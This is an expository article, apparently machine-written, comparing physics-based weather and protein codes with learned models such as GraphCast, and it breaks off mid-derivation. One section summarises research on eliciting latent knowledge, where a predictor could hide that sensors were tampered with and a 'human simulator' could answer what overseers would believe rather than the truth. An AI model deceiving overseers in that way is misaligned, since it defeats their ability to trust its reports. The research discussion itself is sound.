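# Physics-based simulation codes and the learned models that overtook them in weather forecasting and protein structure prediction

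## Simulation code, learned models and the question of readable world models

A computer can predict the behaviour of a physical system in two broad ways. One is to run a *simulation code*, a program that takes a theory of the system written as equations and computes the consequences, either by stepping the equations forward in time or by searching for the arrangement of lowest energy. The other is to use a *learned model*, which predicts without solving the physical equations. People make a learned model by fitting a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters, to records of what happened in the past. Fitting, or training, means nudging the parameters until the formula's outputs match the records.

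For decades simulation codes gave the best weather forecasts. They were also the most principled way to attempt the harder problem of predicting a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. Learned models have since overtaken them on most measures in both fields. This also matters to some AI safety researchers, because one proposal in their field is that an advanced AI system should keep its model of the world in code that people can read.

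### A cooling cup

Newton's law of cooling is small enough to show what reading a simulation code amounts to. It gives the rate at which a hot drink loses heat:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -k\,(T - T_a)$$

Here $T$ is the temperature of the drink, $T_a$ is the temperature of the room and $k$ is a cooling constant. The further the drink is above room temperature, the faster it cools. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026), a thesis about predicting the moisture of dead wood, explains that $k$ combines several physical properties, including the object's thermal mass, its surface area and how well it and its surroundings conduct heat. The law also rests on the assumptions that the drink has one temperature throughout, that the room stays at a constant temperature and that the drink does not warm the room.

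A program can apply this law in time steps. With $k$ at about 0.045 per minute, a room at 23 °C and five-minute steps, each new temperature is 0.8 times the previous one plus 0.2 times the room's. Water that starts at 100 °C cools to 84.6 °C after one step and about 72 °C after two. A weather code also advances in time steps, but with far more quantities and much harder equations.

Those values of $k$ and $T_a$ come from an experiment in *A New Perspective on Newton's Law of Cooling* (2018). The paper lists the measured temperatures of 300 ml of water over 35 minutes beside the predictions of Newton's law and of a modified formula with two extra exponents.

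| Minutes | Measured (°C) | Newton's law (°C) | With extra exponents (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 81 | 84.6 | 80.7 |
| 10 | 70 | 72.2 | 69.4 |
| 15 | 61 | 62.4 | 61.2 |
| 20 | 55 | 54.5 | 55.0 |
| 25 | 51 | 48.2 | 50.1 |
| 30 | 47 | 43.1 | 46.2 |
| 35 | 45 | 39.1 | 43.0 |

A reader can diagnose the error in Newton's law here. Its predictions are too warm at first and too cold at the end, so the real water lost heat faster than the law predicts while it was very hot, and more slowly later. This suggests that the constant $k$ is the term to improve. In still air, the warm air rising off a cup carries heat away faster when the temperature difference is large, and steam carries away a good deal more in the first minutes.

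A reader can also check $k$ without trusting the forecast. *Measurement of the Newton's cooling law time-constant by Arduino* (2021), written for high-school teachers, describes the method, which is to plot the logarithm of the temperature difference against time and see whether the points fall on a straight line. The slope gives $k$. In that experiment, $1/k$ for the water was 1,039 seconds, about 17 minutes.

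Suppose that someone ignores Newton's law, logs several thousand past cups of coffee, and fits a network that predicts later temperature readings from the first few. The network may well be more accurate than the law, because the logged temperatures reflect the effects of steam and rising air even if nobody wrote equations for them. A reader can test the network on cups left out of the fitting and check the log to see what kinds of cups were included. But none of the network's parameters represents the surface area of the mug. If the coffee goes into an insulated flask, someone using Newton's law knows to lower $k$, while someone using the network has to hope that the log included flasks or test the network on one.

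This is usually true of trained networks, but it needn't hold for every network. The thesis on dead wood proves that a network with a single unit can reproduce Newton's law if someone sets its weights by hand. For the five-minute rule above, those weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which anybody could read. The network that the thesis trains to predict the moisture of a half-inch pine dowel from the weather has 21,825 parameters. Moisture cannot fall below zero, but the network's structure allows negative predictions, and the limit enters only through the training data. It is also harder to change how fast the predicted wood responds, which in a cooling law means changing one number. The thesis calls the analytical derivation intractable for a network trained on real data, and instead tries many adjustments to see which predicts best.

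A program is *inspectable*, or readable, if a person can say what each part of it stands for and why it has the form it has. Newton's law of cooling is inspectable. The formula with extra exponents is less clearly so, because the best value of $k$ for the same 300 ml of water is about 0.068 with one pair of exponents and 0.062 with another, so $k$ no longer depends on the cup alone. Full-size physics codes are less clearly inspectable still. In *Machine Learning for Climate Physics and Simulations*, Lai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024) remark that adding physics equations does not necessarily make a model more interpretable, and give weather forecasting codes as their example.

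### Scoring a forecast

*Lead time*, a term used in comparing forecasts, is how far ahead a forecast is made. In the cup example, Newton's law was off by 3.6 °C at a lead time of five minutes, half a degree at 20 minutes and 5.9 °C at 35 minutes.

To reduce a column of such errors to one number, forecasters generally use the *root mean square error* (RMSE). Square each error, average the squares, and take the square root:

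$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{forecast}_i - \text{observed}_i)^2}$$

The RMSE is in the same units as the forecast and gives the typical size of an error, with large errors weighted more heavily. Over the seven readings after the start, it is about 3.3 °C for Newton's law and 0.9 °C for the formula with extra exponents. The second figure makes that formula look more accurate than it is, because the formula passes exactly through the reading at 20 minutes, a sign that it was tuned on this same cup. A fair comparison requires data that wasn't used for fitting.

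An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts for the same period that together express uncertainty. Someone who knows only that the room is between 21 °C and 25 °C can run Newton's law of cooling several times with room temperatures across that range, and gets final temperatures between 37.5 °C and 40.7 °C. The measured final temperature, 45 °C, is well above all of them. An ensemble built this way reflects uncertainty about the inputs but not about the formula, which is a problem for weather services too.

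The *accuracy gap* due to readability is the accuracy lost by using an inspectable program instead of the best one available. For the cup, it would be about 2.4 °C of RMSE if we took the tuned formula at face value as the best available.

### Why AI safety researchers care

A *world model* is the part of a system that represents how the world works and predicts what will happen next. In a chess program, it would include the rules for how pieces move. An AI system that plans real actions would need a much broader world model, which developers currently produce through training rather than write by hand.

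*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a failure that could occur if developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then search for a sequence of actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some sequences would look good because they tamper with the cameras. To predict that footage correctly, the model must in some sense carry the information that tampering took place, but the footage doesn't show it. The problem is to train the model to report that information.

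The obvious approach is to ask questions and reward correct answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the difficulty using two terms from the original report. A "direct translator" answers from what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" answers with whatever a human judge would conclude from the limited evidence available. The two give the same answers and earn the same rewards wherever the judge can see what happened, so training on those cases cannot distinguish between them.

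Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this into a theorem, using a weather reporter as their running example. An AI system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. The developers see the same measurements and can grade answers about them. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers cannot directly grade answers about whether the sun was out, although the system may be able to infer it. The theorem is that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback in training is correct. It leaves open how often such training would work in practice, and it does not cover methods that look inside the system.

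A further obstacle to looking inside a real system is that people and the machine may not share a vocabulary. They do in the formal setting of Friedl and colleagues, where each question names a variable in the causal model of the environment. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the 2021 report, sees learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. The coffee network, for example, could contain a quantity that combines the width of the mug, the draught from the window and the loss of steam in proportions that predict well but correspond to no word in any language. A person who wants to know whether the window is open can't simply look it up. The forum post *core assumptions of elk* describes the general case as a predictor with an arbitrarily alien set of concepts.

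One response is to require that the world model be readable code from the start. People would then have chosen, or at least understood, its variables, and they could answer a question about tampering by finding the right one. Several research groups have worked out proposals of this kind. Another response is to leave the learned model alone and build tools to read it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites some encouraging evidence for this approach, including work that recovered truth-related information from a language model's internal activity without labelled examples.

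If the best predictor of a system is one that no person can follow, a rule requiring code with readable concepts excludes it, and a developer who obeys the rule ends up with a worse predictor than a competitor who doesn't. The competitor might then win customers or build more capable systems first. The essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* is pessimistic about the incentives and argues that the fastest path to more powerful AI will probably continue to reveal little about how the systems work. Developers might accept a small loss of accuracy voluntarily or under light regulation, but a large loss would require nearly universal agreement.

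### Why weather and proteins

Nobody can yet measure how much predictive accuracy an advanced AI would lose if its model of the whole world had to be human-readable. But in some narrower domains, people spent decades writing the best readable predictor they could, and others then trained a network on the same task. Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction are the two clearest examples.

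Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction both have strong theory. The atmosphere obeys known laws of fluid motion and heat, and chemists can approximate the forces between a protein's atoms. Specialists have improved the physics codes in both fields over many years, so learned models are being compared with serious competitors. Both fields also test their predictions publicly. Any forecast can be checked against the weather that follows, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that runs one of the leading physics codes, routinely checks its own. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) applied the same standard checks to learned models. In CASP, a blind test held every two years since 1994, groups predict protein structures that laboratories have not yet published.

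Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction have strong theory, which favours readable code, and plentiful data, which favours learned models. If learned models outperform readable code even where theory is strong, readable code seems unlikely to do better where no good theory exists, as with the behaviour of crowds or markets. Lai and colleagues link the success of learned weather forecasting to data that is abundant and "stationary", meaning that its statistics hold steady over the period of interest. They expect physical knowledge to matter more where records are scarce or where the future differs from the past, as with the climate late this century.

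### Two senses of "emulator"

Many researchers call learned weather models "emulators", which suggests that they merely imitate physics codes. Whether the term fits depends on how strictly one defines it.

In the strict sense, an emulator is a stand-in for a particular program. *Known Boundary Emulation of Complex Computer Models* (Vernon, 2018) describes it as a fast statistical construct that mimics a slow computer model and estimates its own uncertainty. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar definition from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, which describes emulation as "reproducing the behavior of complex, process-based models" by simpler means. An emulator of this kind is attractive because it is fast, but it inherits the biases of the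 program it copies.

In the loose sense, an emulator need not be based on a simulation program. Lai and colleagues use the word for any model that fits data and bypasses the physical equations, and Schmidt and colleagues also include models that learn only from observations. The coffee network is an emulator in this sense, even though no simulation of coffee was involved in making it.

Learned weather models fall between the two. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) compares six of them, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's own AIFS. Five of the six learned only from ERA5 or products derived from it. ERA5 is a *reanalysis*, a gridded estimate of the atmosphere over past decades. ECMWF made it by running a physics code, the 2016 version of its forecasting system, through the historical period and repeatedly correcting the result with observations.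 The code filled in places and heights that had no instruments, and the observations kept it from drifting.

Because of that correction, a network trained on ERA5 can forecast better than the physics code used to produce ERA5. A physics forecast for next week runs without new observations to correct it, whereas the reanalysis was corrected with observations throughout. *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024) suggests that any advantage learned models have over conventional ones likely comes from this closer match to observations. The networks still depend on physics codes, because ERA5 could not have been produced without one, and without ERA5 they would have had no complete picture of the atmosphere to learn from.

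A usable middle definition is a learned model trained to reproduce either the output of a simulation code or data that such a code helped produce. GraphCast meets this definition because it was trained on data of the second kind. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for protein structure, does not straightforwardly meet it, because it learned chiefly from structures that laboratories had determined by experiment rather than from folding simulations. When a learned model beats physics code at weather forecasting, one can fairly object that physics code helped produce its training data, but that objection is much weaker for protein structure prediction.

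## How a physics-based weather forecast is computed and where it goes wrong

ERA5 was produced with an older version of the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the physics code that ECMWF runs every day to forecast the weather. Meteorologists call this kind of forecasting *numerical weather prediction* (NWP). It starts with observations from satellites, weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. *Data assimilation*, which itself relies on the forecasting code, combines these with a short earlier forecast to estimate the current state of the whole atmosphere. The IFS then steps that state forward in time, and ECMWF repeats the run from slightly different starting states to see how much the outcome varies. Finally, *post-processing* applies a statistical correction to the output.

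### The equations

The main quantities in the IFS are wind, temperature, humidity and pressure. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) sets out the equations for them in a form that suits a rotating sphere with mountains on it. They become shorter with pressure as the vertical coordinate and some small terms left out:

| Law | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | $\frac{D\mathbf{v}}{Dt} = -\nabla\phi - f\,\mathbf{k}\times\mathbf{v} + P_{\mathbf{v}}$ | Pressure differences accelerate the air, and the Earth's rotation turns it |
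| Vertical balance | $\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = -\rho g$ | The pressure at any height supports the weight of the air above |
| Gas law | $p = \rho R T$ | At a given pressure, warm air is less dense than cold air |
| Mass | $\nabla\cdot\mathbf{v} + \frac{\partial \omega}{\partial p} = 0$ | Where winds flow together, air must move up or down |
| Energy | $\frac{DT}{Dt} = \frac{\kappa T \omega}{p} + P_T$ | Air warms when it is compressed and cools when it expands |
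| Moisture | $\frac{Dq}{Dt} = P_q$ | Water vapour travels with the air unless it condenses or more evaporates |

$D/Dt$ is the rate of change following a moving parcel of air. $\mathbf{v}$ is the horizontal wind, $p$ is pressure, $z$ is height, $\rho$ is density, $T$ is temperature and $q$ is the fraction of the air's mass that is water vapour. $\phi$ is the height of a pressure surface multiplied by gravity $g$, so $\nabla\phi$ measures how steeply that surface slopes. $\omega$ is the rate at which a parcel's pressure changes, $f$ is the strength of the Earth's rotation effect at a given latitude, $\mathbf{k}$ points upwards, and $R$ and $\kappa$ are constants for air. The $P$ terms represent processes too small for the grid to resolve.

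These equations are as easy to read as Newton's law of cooling. The energy equation, for example, describes the cooling with height that hikers notice. With $\kappa$ at about 0.286, it gives a final temperature of about 6.5 °C for dry air that starts at 15 °C and rises from a pressure of 1000 hPa to 900 hPa, a climb of roughly 900 metres.

The vertical balance is a simplification that leaves out the vertical acceleration of air. This acceleration hardly matters for a weather front hundreds of kilometres long, but it matters a great deal inside a thunderstorm. ECMWF keeps a research version of the code that includes it.

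### The grid and the time step

These equations can't be solved with pen and paper. Warner's textbook chapter on them explains that modellers have to convert them into a form that can be solved numerically. The IFS does this on a grid of columns about 9 km apart. Each column has 137 levels, and ECMWF puts the top one at a pressure of 0.01 hPa, about 80 km up. The grid has about 6.6 million columns and 900 million points, each with its own wind, temperature and humidity. The shortest wave it represents spans four grid points, or a little over 30 km.

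At this spacing the IFS has used a time step of 450 seconds, so a 15-day forecast takes 2,880 steps. A simple scheme that computes the change at each point only from the neighbouring points becomes unstable once the wind carries air across more than about one grid cell per step. For a jet stream of 100 metres per second and 9 km cells, that would limit the step to 90 seconds and require at least five times as many steps. The IFS instead uses a *semi-Lagrangian* scheme, which calculates where the air arriving at each grid point was one step earlier and interpolates its properties from the points around that location. This allows the jet stream to cross five cells in one step.

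Finer grids require much more computation. DKRZ's *IFS*, a data page from the German Climate Computing Center, lists 6,599,680 columns for runs at about 9 km and 26,306,560 for runs at about 4 km, so halving the spacing quadruples the number of columns. The time step usually has to shrink in proportion, which brings the increase in work to about eight times, or about sixteen if the number of levels also doubles. When ECMWF planned such a refinement for 1989–1992, the computers it expected to have were not fast enough. The semi-Lagrangian scheme and a grid with fewer points near the poles made up for much of the shortfall in computing speed.

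### Clouds that fall between the grid points

A thundercloud's updraught may be only about a kilometre wide, yet it carries heat and moisture up through most of the lower atmosphere. A *parametrisation* is a simplified formula for the combined effect of such small-scale processes on the quantities that the grid represents. ECMWF's *Atmospheric physics* describes the approach as a mixture of statistical methods and simplified physical models. For example, the convection scheme, which handles rising cloudy air, predicts how convective clouds affect their surroundings without predicting any individual cloud.

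In each column, the code first lifts an imaginary parcel of air, slightly warmer and moister than its surroundings, and checks whether it forms a cloud and keeps rising. If the cloud would be more than 200 hPa deep, the code treats it as deep convection and represents all such clouds in the column by a single rising plume. The mass in the plume obeys a budget:

$$-g\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial p} = E - D$$

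$M$ is the upward flow of mass, $E$ is the air that the plume draws in from the sides, and $D$ is the air that it loses. Heat and water have budgets of the same kind. These budgets come from theory, since mass, energy and water are conserved.

The budget doesn't give the size of $E$. ECMWF's documentation sets the fraction of its own mass that a deep plume draws in per metre of ascent at

$$0.00175 \times (1.3 - RH) \times s$$

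where $RH$ is the relative humidity of the surrounding air and $s$ is a factor that equals 1 at the cloud base and shrinks with height. At the cloud base the plume therefore draws in 7% of its mass per 100 metres when the relative humidity is 90%, and 14% when it is 50%. Observations and detailed cloud simulations support the direction of this effect, because dry surroundings do weaken clouds. But no theory supplies the 0.00175 or the 1.3. ECMWF chose the expression as the simplest way to represent the sensitivity.

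The scheme again uses a physical argument to set the strength of the whole plume. Warm, moist air beneath cooler air holds energy that convection can release, and the scheme assumes that convection uses up this energy over a certain time. The code estimates that time from the cloud's depth and the speed of its updraught, then multiplies it by a factor that depends on grid spacing. For grids finer than 8 km, the German weather service fitted this factor empirically, using runs over Europe.

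Rain formation involves more tuning. Cloud water begins to turn into rain once it exceeds 0.3 grams per kilogram of air over sea, or 0.5 over land. Another constant controls the rate. In the latest version of the IFS, ECMWF multiplied that rate by 0.8 over land and 0.9 over ocean for shallower clouds, and by 1.11 for deep clouds in certain conditions. ECMWF concedes that the plume probably still holds too much water, but a higher rate would make the scheme rain too efficiently and leave too little cloud behind. This tuning limits how readable the code is, because a reader can see what the constant stands for but can't derive its value.

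### Finding the starting state

A forecast needs a value for every variable at every grid point, but there are far fewer observations than values needed. *DARC Technical Report No. 2* explains that forecasters fill the gaps with the *background*, a short forecast made from the previous estimate of the atmosphere's state.

Since November 1997, ECMWF has combined the background with observations by *four-dimensional variational assimilation* (4D-Var). The method looks for the starting state that leads to the best match with the observations over a period of time, currently 12 hours, without straying too far from the background. "Best" means that it minimises a cost function, which ECMWF's documentation gives as

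$$J(\delta x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta x^{T} B^{-1}\,\delta x + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\big(H_i\,\delta x(t_i) - d_i\big)^{T} R_i^{-1}\big(H_i\,\delta x(t_i) - d_i\big)$$

The left-hand term penalises departures from the background, and the sum penalises disagreement with the observations.

- $\delta x$ is the unknown: the correction to the background at the start of the 12 hours.
- $B$ describes the errors to expect in the background, including how they go together. If the background is too warm in one place, it is probably too warm nearby.
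- $d_i$ is the difference between the observations in time slot $i$ and what the background forecast predicted for them. Each slot lasts 15 minutes.
- $\delta x(t_i)$ is the correction carried forward to slot $i$ by a simplified, linear version of the forecasting code.
- $H_i$ translates the state of the atmosphere into what an instrument measures. A satellite measures radiation, for example, so $H_i$ has to turn temperature and humidity into radiation.
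- $R_i$ describes the errors to expect in the observations.

In an example with one temperature and one thermometer, the background is 10 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and the thermometer reads 12 °C with a typical error of 0.5 °C. The best correction to the background, $\delta x$, minimizes $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta x - 2)^2/0.25$, which gives $\delta x = 1.6$. The best estimate is therefore 11.6 °C, closer to the thermometer reading because the thermometer is more reliable. Its typical error is about 0.45 °C, smaller than that of either source alone.

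The full version does this for a vast number of values at once and across time. Because the code carries the correction forward, a pressure reading at six in the evening can alter the estimate of the wind upstream at nine in the morning. ECMWF minimises the function in four rounds. In each round, it runs the full code through the 12 hours at 9 km, compares the result with the observations, and then uses the linear version on a coarser grid to search for a better correction. The operational system also adds terms to suppress spurious fast waves and allow for errors in the forecasting code itself.

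The result is an *analysis*, a gridded estimate of the state of the atmosphere. Daily analyses are awkward to use as a historical record because each upgrade of the code can look like a change in the climate, so ECMWF used a single version for all of its ERA5 reanalysis. ERA5 gives hourly values back to 1940 on a grid of about 31 km. Observations closely constrain its winds and temperatures in recent decades, but its rainfall comes from short forecasts, which depend heavily on the convection scheme. A network trained on ERA5 rainfall therefore learns partly from that scheme's output. The next reanalysis, ERA6, uses a newer version of the IFS, cycle 49r2, according to *Introduction to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026).

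### Running the forecast fifty-one times

ECMWF runs its 51-member ensemble forecast, ENS, twice a day, out to 15 days. The control run starts from the best available analysis, and the other 50 runs start from altered states. The alterations come partly from a set of parallel data assimilations and partly from a calculation of which small changes would grow fastest.

Varying only the starting state in ENS would not reflect errors in the formulas, as with the ensemble for the cooling cup. ECMWF therefore also randomly varies uncertain quantities inside the parametrisations. It has to judge how much to vary them and how to alter the starting states. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025) shows two members that started on 17 February 2023 with a Tropical Cyclone Freddy that had two centres. The error arose when ECMWF shifted the members' starting states towards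 that of the control run. The new version shifts only the large-scale patterns, so each member keeps its own cyclone.

For many years ECMWF also issued a single forecast, known as HRES, on a finer grid than the ensemble's. In 2023 ECMWF refined the ensemble's grid from 18 km to 9 km, the same as that of HRES (ECMWF, *IFS upgrade brings many improvements and unifies medium-range resolutions*). A later upgrade made HRES identical to the control run, and in 2026 ECMWF stopped issuing it as a separate product. The name still appears in comparisons with learned models, which have usually used HRES as the single-forecast benchmark.

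### Correcting the output

The IFS predicts an average over a patch of land several kilometres wide, while a user may want the temperature in one cold valley. Ensembles also tend to be overconfident, meaning their members differ less from each other than from the weather that follows. Post-processing uses past forecasts and the matching observations to correct both problems.

*Ensemble model output statistics* (EMOS), which Tilmann Gneiting, Adrian Raftery and colleagues introduced in 2005, is a widely used method. In its basic form it replaces the ensemble with a bell curve:

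$$T \sim \mathcal{N}\big(a + b\,\bar{x},\; c + d\,s^2\big)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of the ensemble and $s^2$ is its variance, the square of the spread. The numbers $a$ and $b$ correct the average, while $c$ and $d$ correct the spread. If the ensemble's spread doesn't help predict the size of the error, the fitted value of $d$ will be near zero.

Suppose the ensemble for the valley has an average of 4 °C and a variance of 1. A bell curve with that average and variance gives a chance of frost of about 3 in 100,000. If the values estimated from past forecasts for the valley are $a = -1.5$, $b = 1$, $c = 1$ and $d = 2$, the corrected curve has an average of 2.5 °C and a variance of 3, and the chance of frost is about 7%.

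The fit usually minimises the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which measures the error of a whole predicted distribution:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2\,dx$$

$F(x)$ is the predicted probability of a value no higher than $x$, and $y$ is the observed value. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}$ is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a single value has a CRPS equal to its absolute error, and a distribution scores well when it is narrow and centered near $y$.

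EMOS is a purely statistical correction with four fitted numbers for each place and lead time, so it can't restore a storm that every ensemble member missed. Its use means that the forecasts people receive have long been part physics and part statistics. It also complicates comparisons with learned models, because a model fitted to observations learns to correct for local quirks during training. Testing such a model against uncorrected physics output at weather stations gives it an advantage that a correction that takes little computation might remove.

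### Where the errors come from

Some of a forecast's error comes from the analysis, which is only an estimate of the atmosphere's starting state. Researchers can gauge this error by running the same code from two weather services' analyses, and the effect of the grid by running it from the same starting state at two resolutions. The grid blurs coastlines and mountains and misses anything much smaller than 30 km across. Computing shortcuts add to the error. For example, the IFS runs its full radiation calculation only once an hour and on a coarser grid.

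Errors in the parametrisations often show up as a bias that remains after averaging over many forecasts. In the IFS, for example, showers that formed near a coast had long stayed there when they should have drifted inland. The parametrisations work on each column separately, so rain from the convection scheme fell where it formed. Version 50r1 passes a large part of that rain to the cloud scheme, where the wind can carry it. A comparison with radar for June 2024 showed that this improved rainfall forecasts over Europe. A fix can also expose or create an error elsewhere. New assumptions about airborne particles helped improve tropical temperatures and winds, but Polichtchouk and colleagues report that they were also the main reason errors in the height of the 50 hPa pressure surface, about 20 km up, grew by as much as 15%.

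Chaos then amplifies all of these errors. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple weather simulation from a printout that rounded one value from 0.506127 to 0.506, and the new run soon looked nothing like the old one. The real atmosphere behaves similarly. By common estimates, small errors in large-scale weather patterns double about every two days, which would make them 32 times as large after ten days. Halving the error in the starting state would then extend equally good forecasts by only about two days. Errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster and spread to larger scales, so even a nearly perfect code probably could not predict day-to-day weather much beyond two weeks.

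### Forty-seven years of improvement

In a 2015 review in *Nature*, Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet found that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had gained about one day of lead time per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. If errors double every two days, gaining a day requires cutting the early error by about 30%.

Computing power accounts for part of the progress. When ECMWF issued its first operational forecast on 1 August 1979, its model had a grid spacing of 208 km and 19 vertical levels. By ECMWF's count, the number of values simulated at any one time has grown from under 1 million to 452 billion, including all 51 ensemble members. Better use of observations also mattered. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere, which has few weather stations, used to be clearly worse than those for the Northern Hemisphere.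 The gap largely closed after 1999, and Bauer and colleagues credit variational assimilation and the satellite data it made usable.

The current version of the IFS, cycle 50r1, went live at ECMWF on 12 May 2026, about eighteen months after the previous operational version. It keeps the same grid, and the main changes are a new ocean and sea-ice model, data assimilation that treats the atmosphere and ocean together, and the revised convection scheme. Polichtchouk and colleagues compared more than 420 of its control forecasts with its predecessor's. Forecasts of temperature and wind at some heights in the tropics improved by up to 7%. Forecasts of rainfall, cloud cover and wind over the sea improved by 1–2%, while those of tropical temperature near the ground became 1–2% worse. The 1–2% gains are in variables that most people notice, and they are a useful comparison for the gains that learned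 models have made.

The ensemble's results depend more on the choice of score. The average of its members became 1–2% more accurate for rainfall and wind near the ground, but the CRPS for both became worse by up to 3%. For wind, this is largely because ECMWF reduced the random variation in the parametrisations, which narrowed the ensemble's spread by 15%. Some of the old spread was spurious, but it also helped cover the difference between the wind at one weather station and the average over a 9 km grid cell. Once Polichtchouk and colleagues accounted for that difference, the two versions had nearly the same CRPS for wind, and the apparent loss for rainfall was half as large.

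## How GraphCast and GenCast work and how they scored against physics

ECMWF's latest upgrade of the IFS made its forecasts of rain and of wind near the ground 1–2% more accurate. Google DeepMind's learned models beat ECMWF's forecasts by considerably more. GraphCast, which makes a single forecast, beat ECMWF's single forecast, HRES, in 2023. GenCast, which makes an ensemble, beat ECMWF's ensemble, ENS, in 2024. Newer models, including Google's WeatherNext 2 and 3, have since outperformed both GraphCast and GenCast.

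GraphCast and GenCast replace only the part of forecasting that predicts how the atmosphere will change. They still need a starting analysis, which a physics code helps produce.

### One six-hour step of GraphCast

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues described GraphCast in the *Science* paper *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*. GraphCast takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. The earlier state helps because comparing it with the current one shows whether each quantity has been rising or falling.

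A state covers the globe at a spacing of 0.25° in latitude and longitude (about 28 km at the equator), or just over a million grid points. Each point has five surface values, such as the temperature two metres above the ground, and six quantities at each of 37 pressure levels. That is 227 numbers per point and about 236 million in all. The network also receives inputs that it doesn't predict, such as the height of the ground and the time of day.

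The points on a latitude-longitude grid crowd together near the poles, so GraphCast does most of its computation on a mesh that covers the sphere almost evenly. The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. Each round of refinement splits every triangle into four and pushes the new corners out to the surface of the sphere. After six rounds, the mesh has 40,962 corners, or nodes, each a little over 100 km from its neighbours.

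The *encoder* moves the data from the grid to the mesh. For each mesh node, a small neural network condenses the data from nearby grid points into a list of 512 numbers. There are about 25 grid points for every node.

The next stage is *message passing*, in which each node repeatedly updates its list using the lists of the nodes it is connected to. Leaving out some details, one round is

$$m_{s\to r} = f(e_{s\to r},\, v_s,\, v_r), \qquad v_r \leftarrow v_r + g\Big(v_r,\; \sum_s m_{s\to r}\Big)$$

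Here $v_s$ and $v_r$ are the lists at a sending node and a receiving node, and $e_{s\to r}$ describes the connection between them, starting with its length and direction. The function $f$ computes a message for each connection. The receiving node adds up its incoming messages, and $g$ turns the total into a change to that node's list.

A simple choice of $f$ and $g$ simulates heat conduction. Let each list be a single temperature, let the message be $0.1 \times (v_s - v_r)$, and let $g$ return the sum of the messages. A node at 10 °C with neighbours at 12 °C and 14 °C then warms to 10.6 °C, as it would in one step of a basic simulation code. In GraphCast, $f$ and $g$ are small neural networks, with a different pair for each of 16 rounds. Training sets all of their parameters, and the whole model has about 36.7 million.

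Sixteen rounds of messages between immediate neighbours would carry information less than 2,000 km, but a jet stream of 100 metres per second carries air further than that in six hours. GraphCast therefore keeps the connections from every earlier stage of the splitting, including those of the original icosahedron, which are about 7,000 km long. A message can then cross an ocean in one round, while the short connections handle local detail.

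Finally, the *decoder* returns to the grid. For each grid point, it uses the three mesh nodes at the corners of the surrounding triangle to compute a change in each of the 227 values. Adding these changes to the current state gives the forecast for six hours ahead. That forecast and the current state become the input for the next step, and 40 steps produce a ten-day forecast. The IFS, with its 450-second time step, would need 1,920 steps to cover the same period.

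### What the training rewards

GraphCast's parameters start out random. Training compares its forecasts with what ERA5 holds for the same times and nudges the parameters to reduce a weighted squared error, which *GraphCast* (2022), the long preprint of the *Science* paper, gives in full. For a forecast of $T$ steps it amounts to

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G}\sum_{j} s_j\, w_j\, a_i\,\big(\hat{x}^{\tau}_{i,j} - x^{\tau}_{i,j}\big)^2$$

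averaged over many starting dates. The symbols mean the following:

- $\hat{x}^{\tau}_{i,j}$ is the forecast of quantity $j$ at grid point $i$ after $\tau$ steps, and $x^{\tau}_{i,j}$ is the ERA5 value.
- $a_i$ is the area of the grid cell, so that the crowded cells near the poles don't dominate.
- $s_j$ puts the quantities on a common scale. It is smaller for those that usually change a lot in six hours.
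- $w_j$ is a weight that DeepMind chose. For quantities above the surface it is proportional to pressure, so an error at 50 hPa, about 20 km up, counts for a twentieth as much as one at 1000 hPa.

The formula has no term for the conservation of mass or energy and does not refer to the equations of motion. GraphCast learned whatever regularities it reproduces because they helped it predict ERA5.

DeepMind first trained GraphCast to predict a single step. Small errors compound when a model runs on its own output, so DeepMind then trained it on gradually longer forecasts, up to 12 steps, or three days. This made GraphCast better at long lead times but also made its forecasts blurrier.

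### Why squared error blurs a forecast

Suppose the same starting state could lead to several outcomes, because it leaves out details too small or too uncertain to record. Let $Y$ be the outcome at one place, with average $\mu$, and let $c$ be the forecast. The expected squared error is

$$E\big[(c-Y)^2\big] = (c-\mu)^2 + 2(c-\mu)\,E[\mu - Y] + E\big[(\mu-Y)^2\big] = (c-\mu)^2 + \text{Var}(Y)$$

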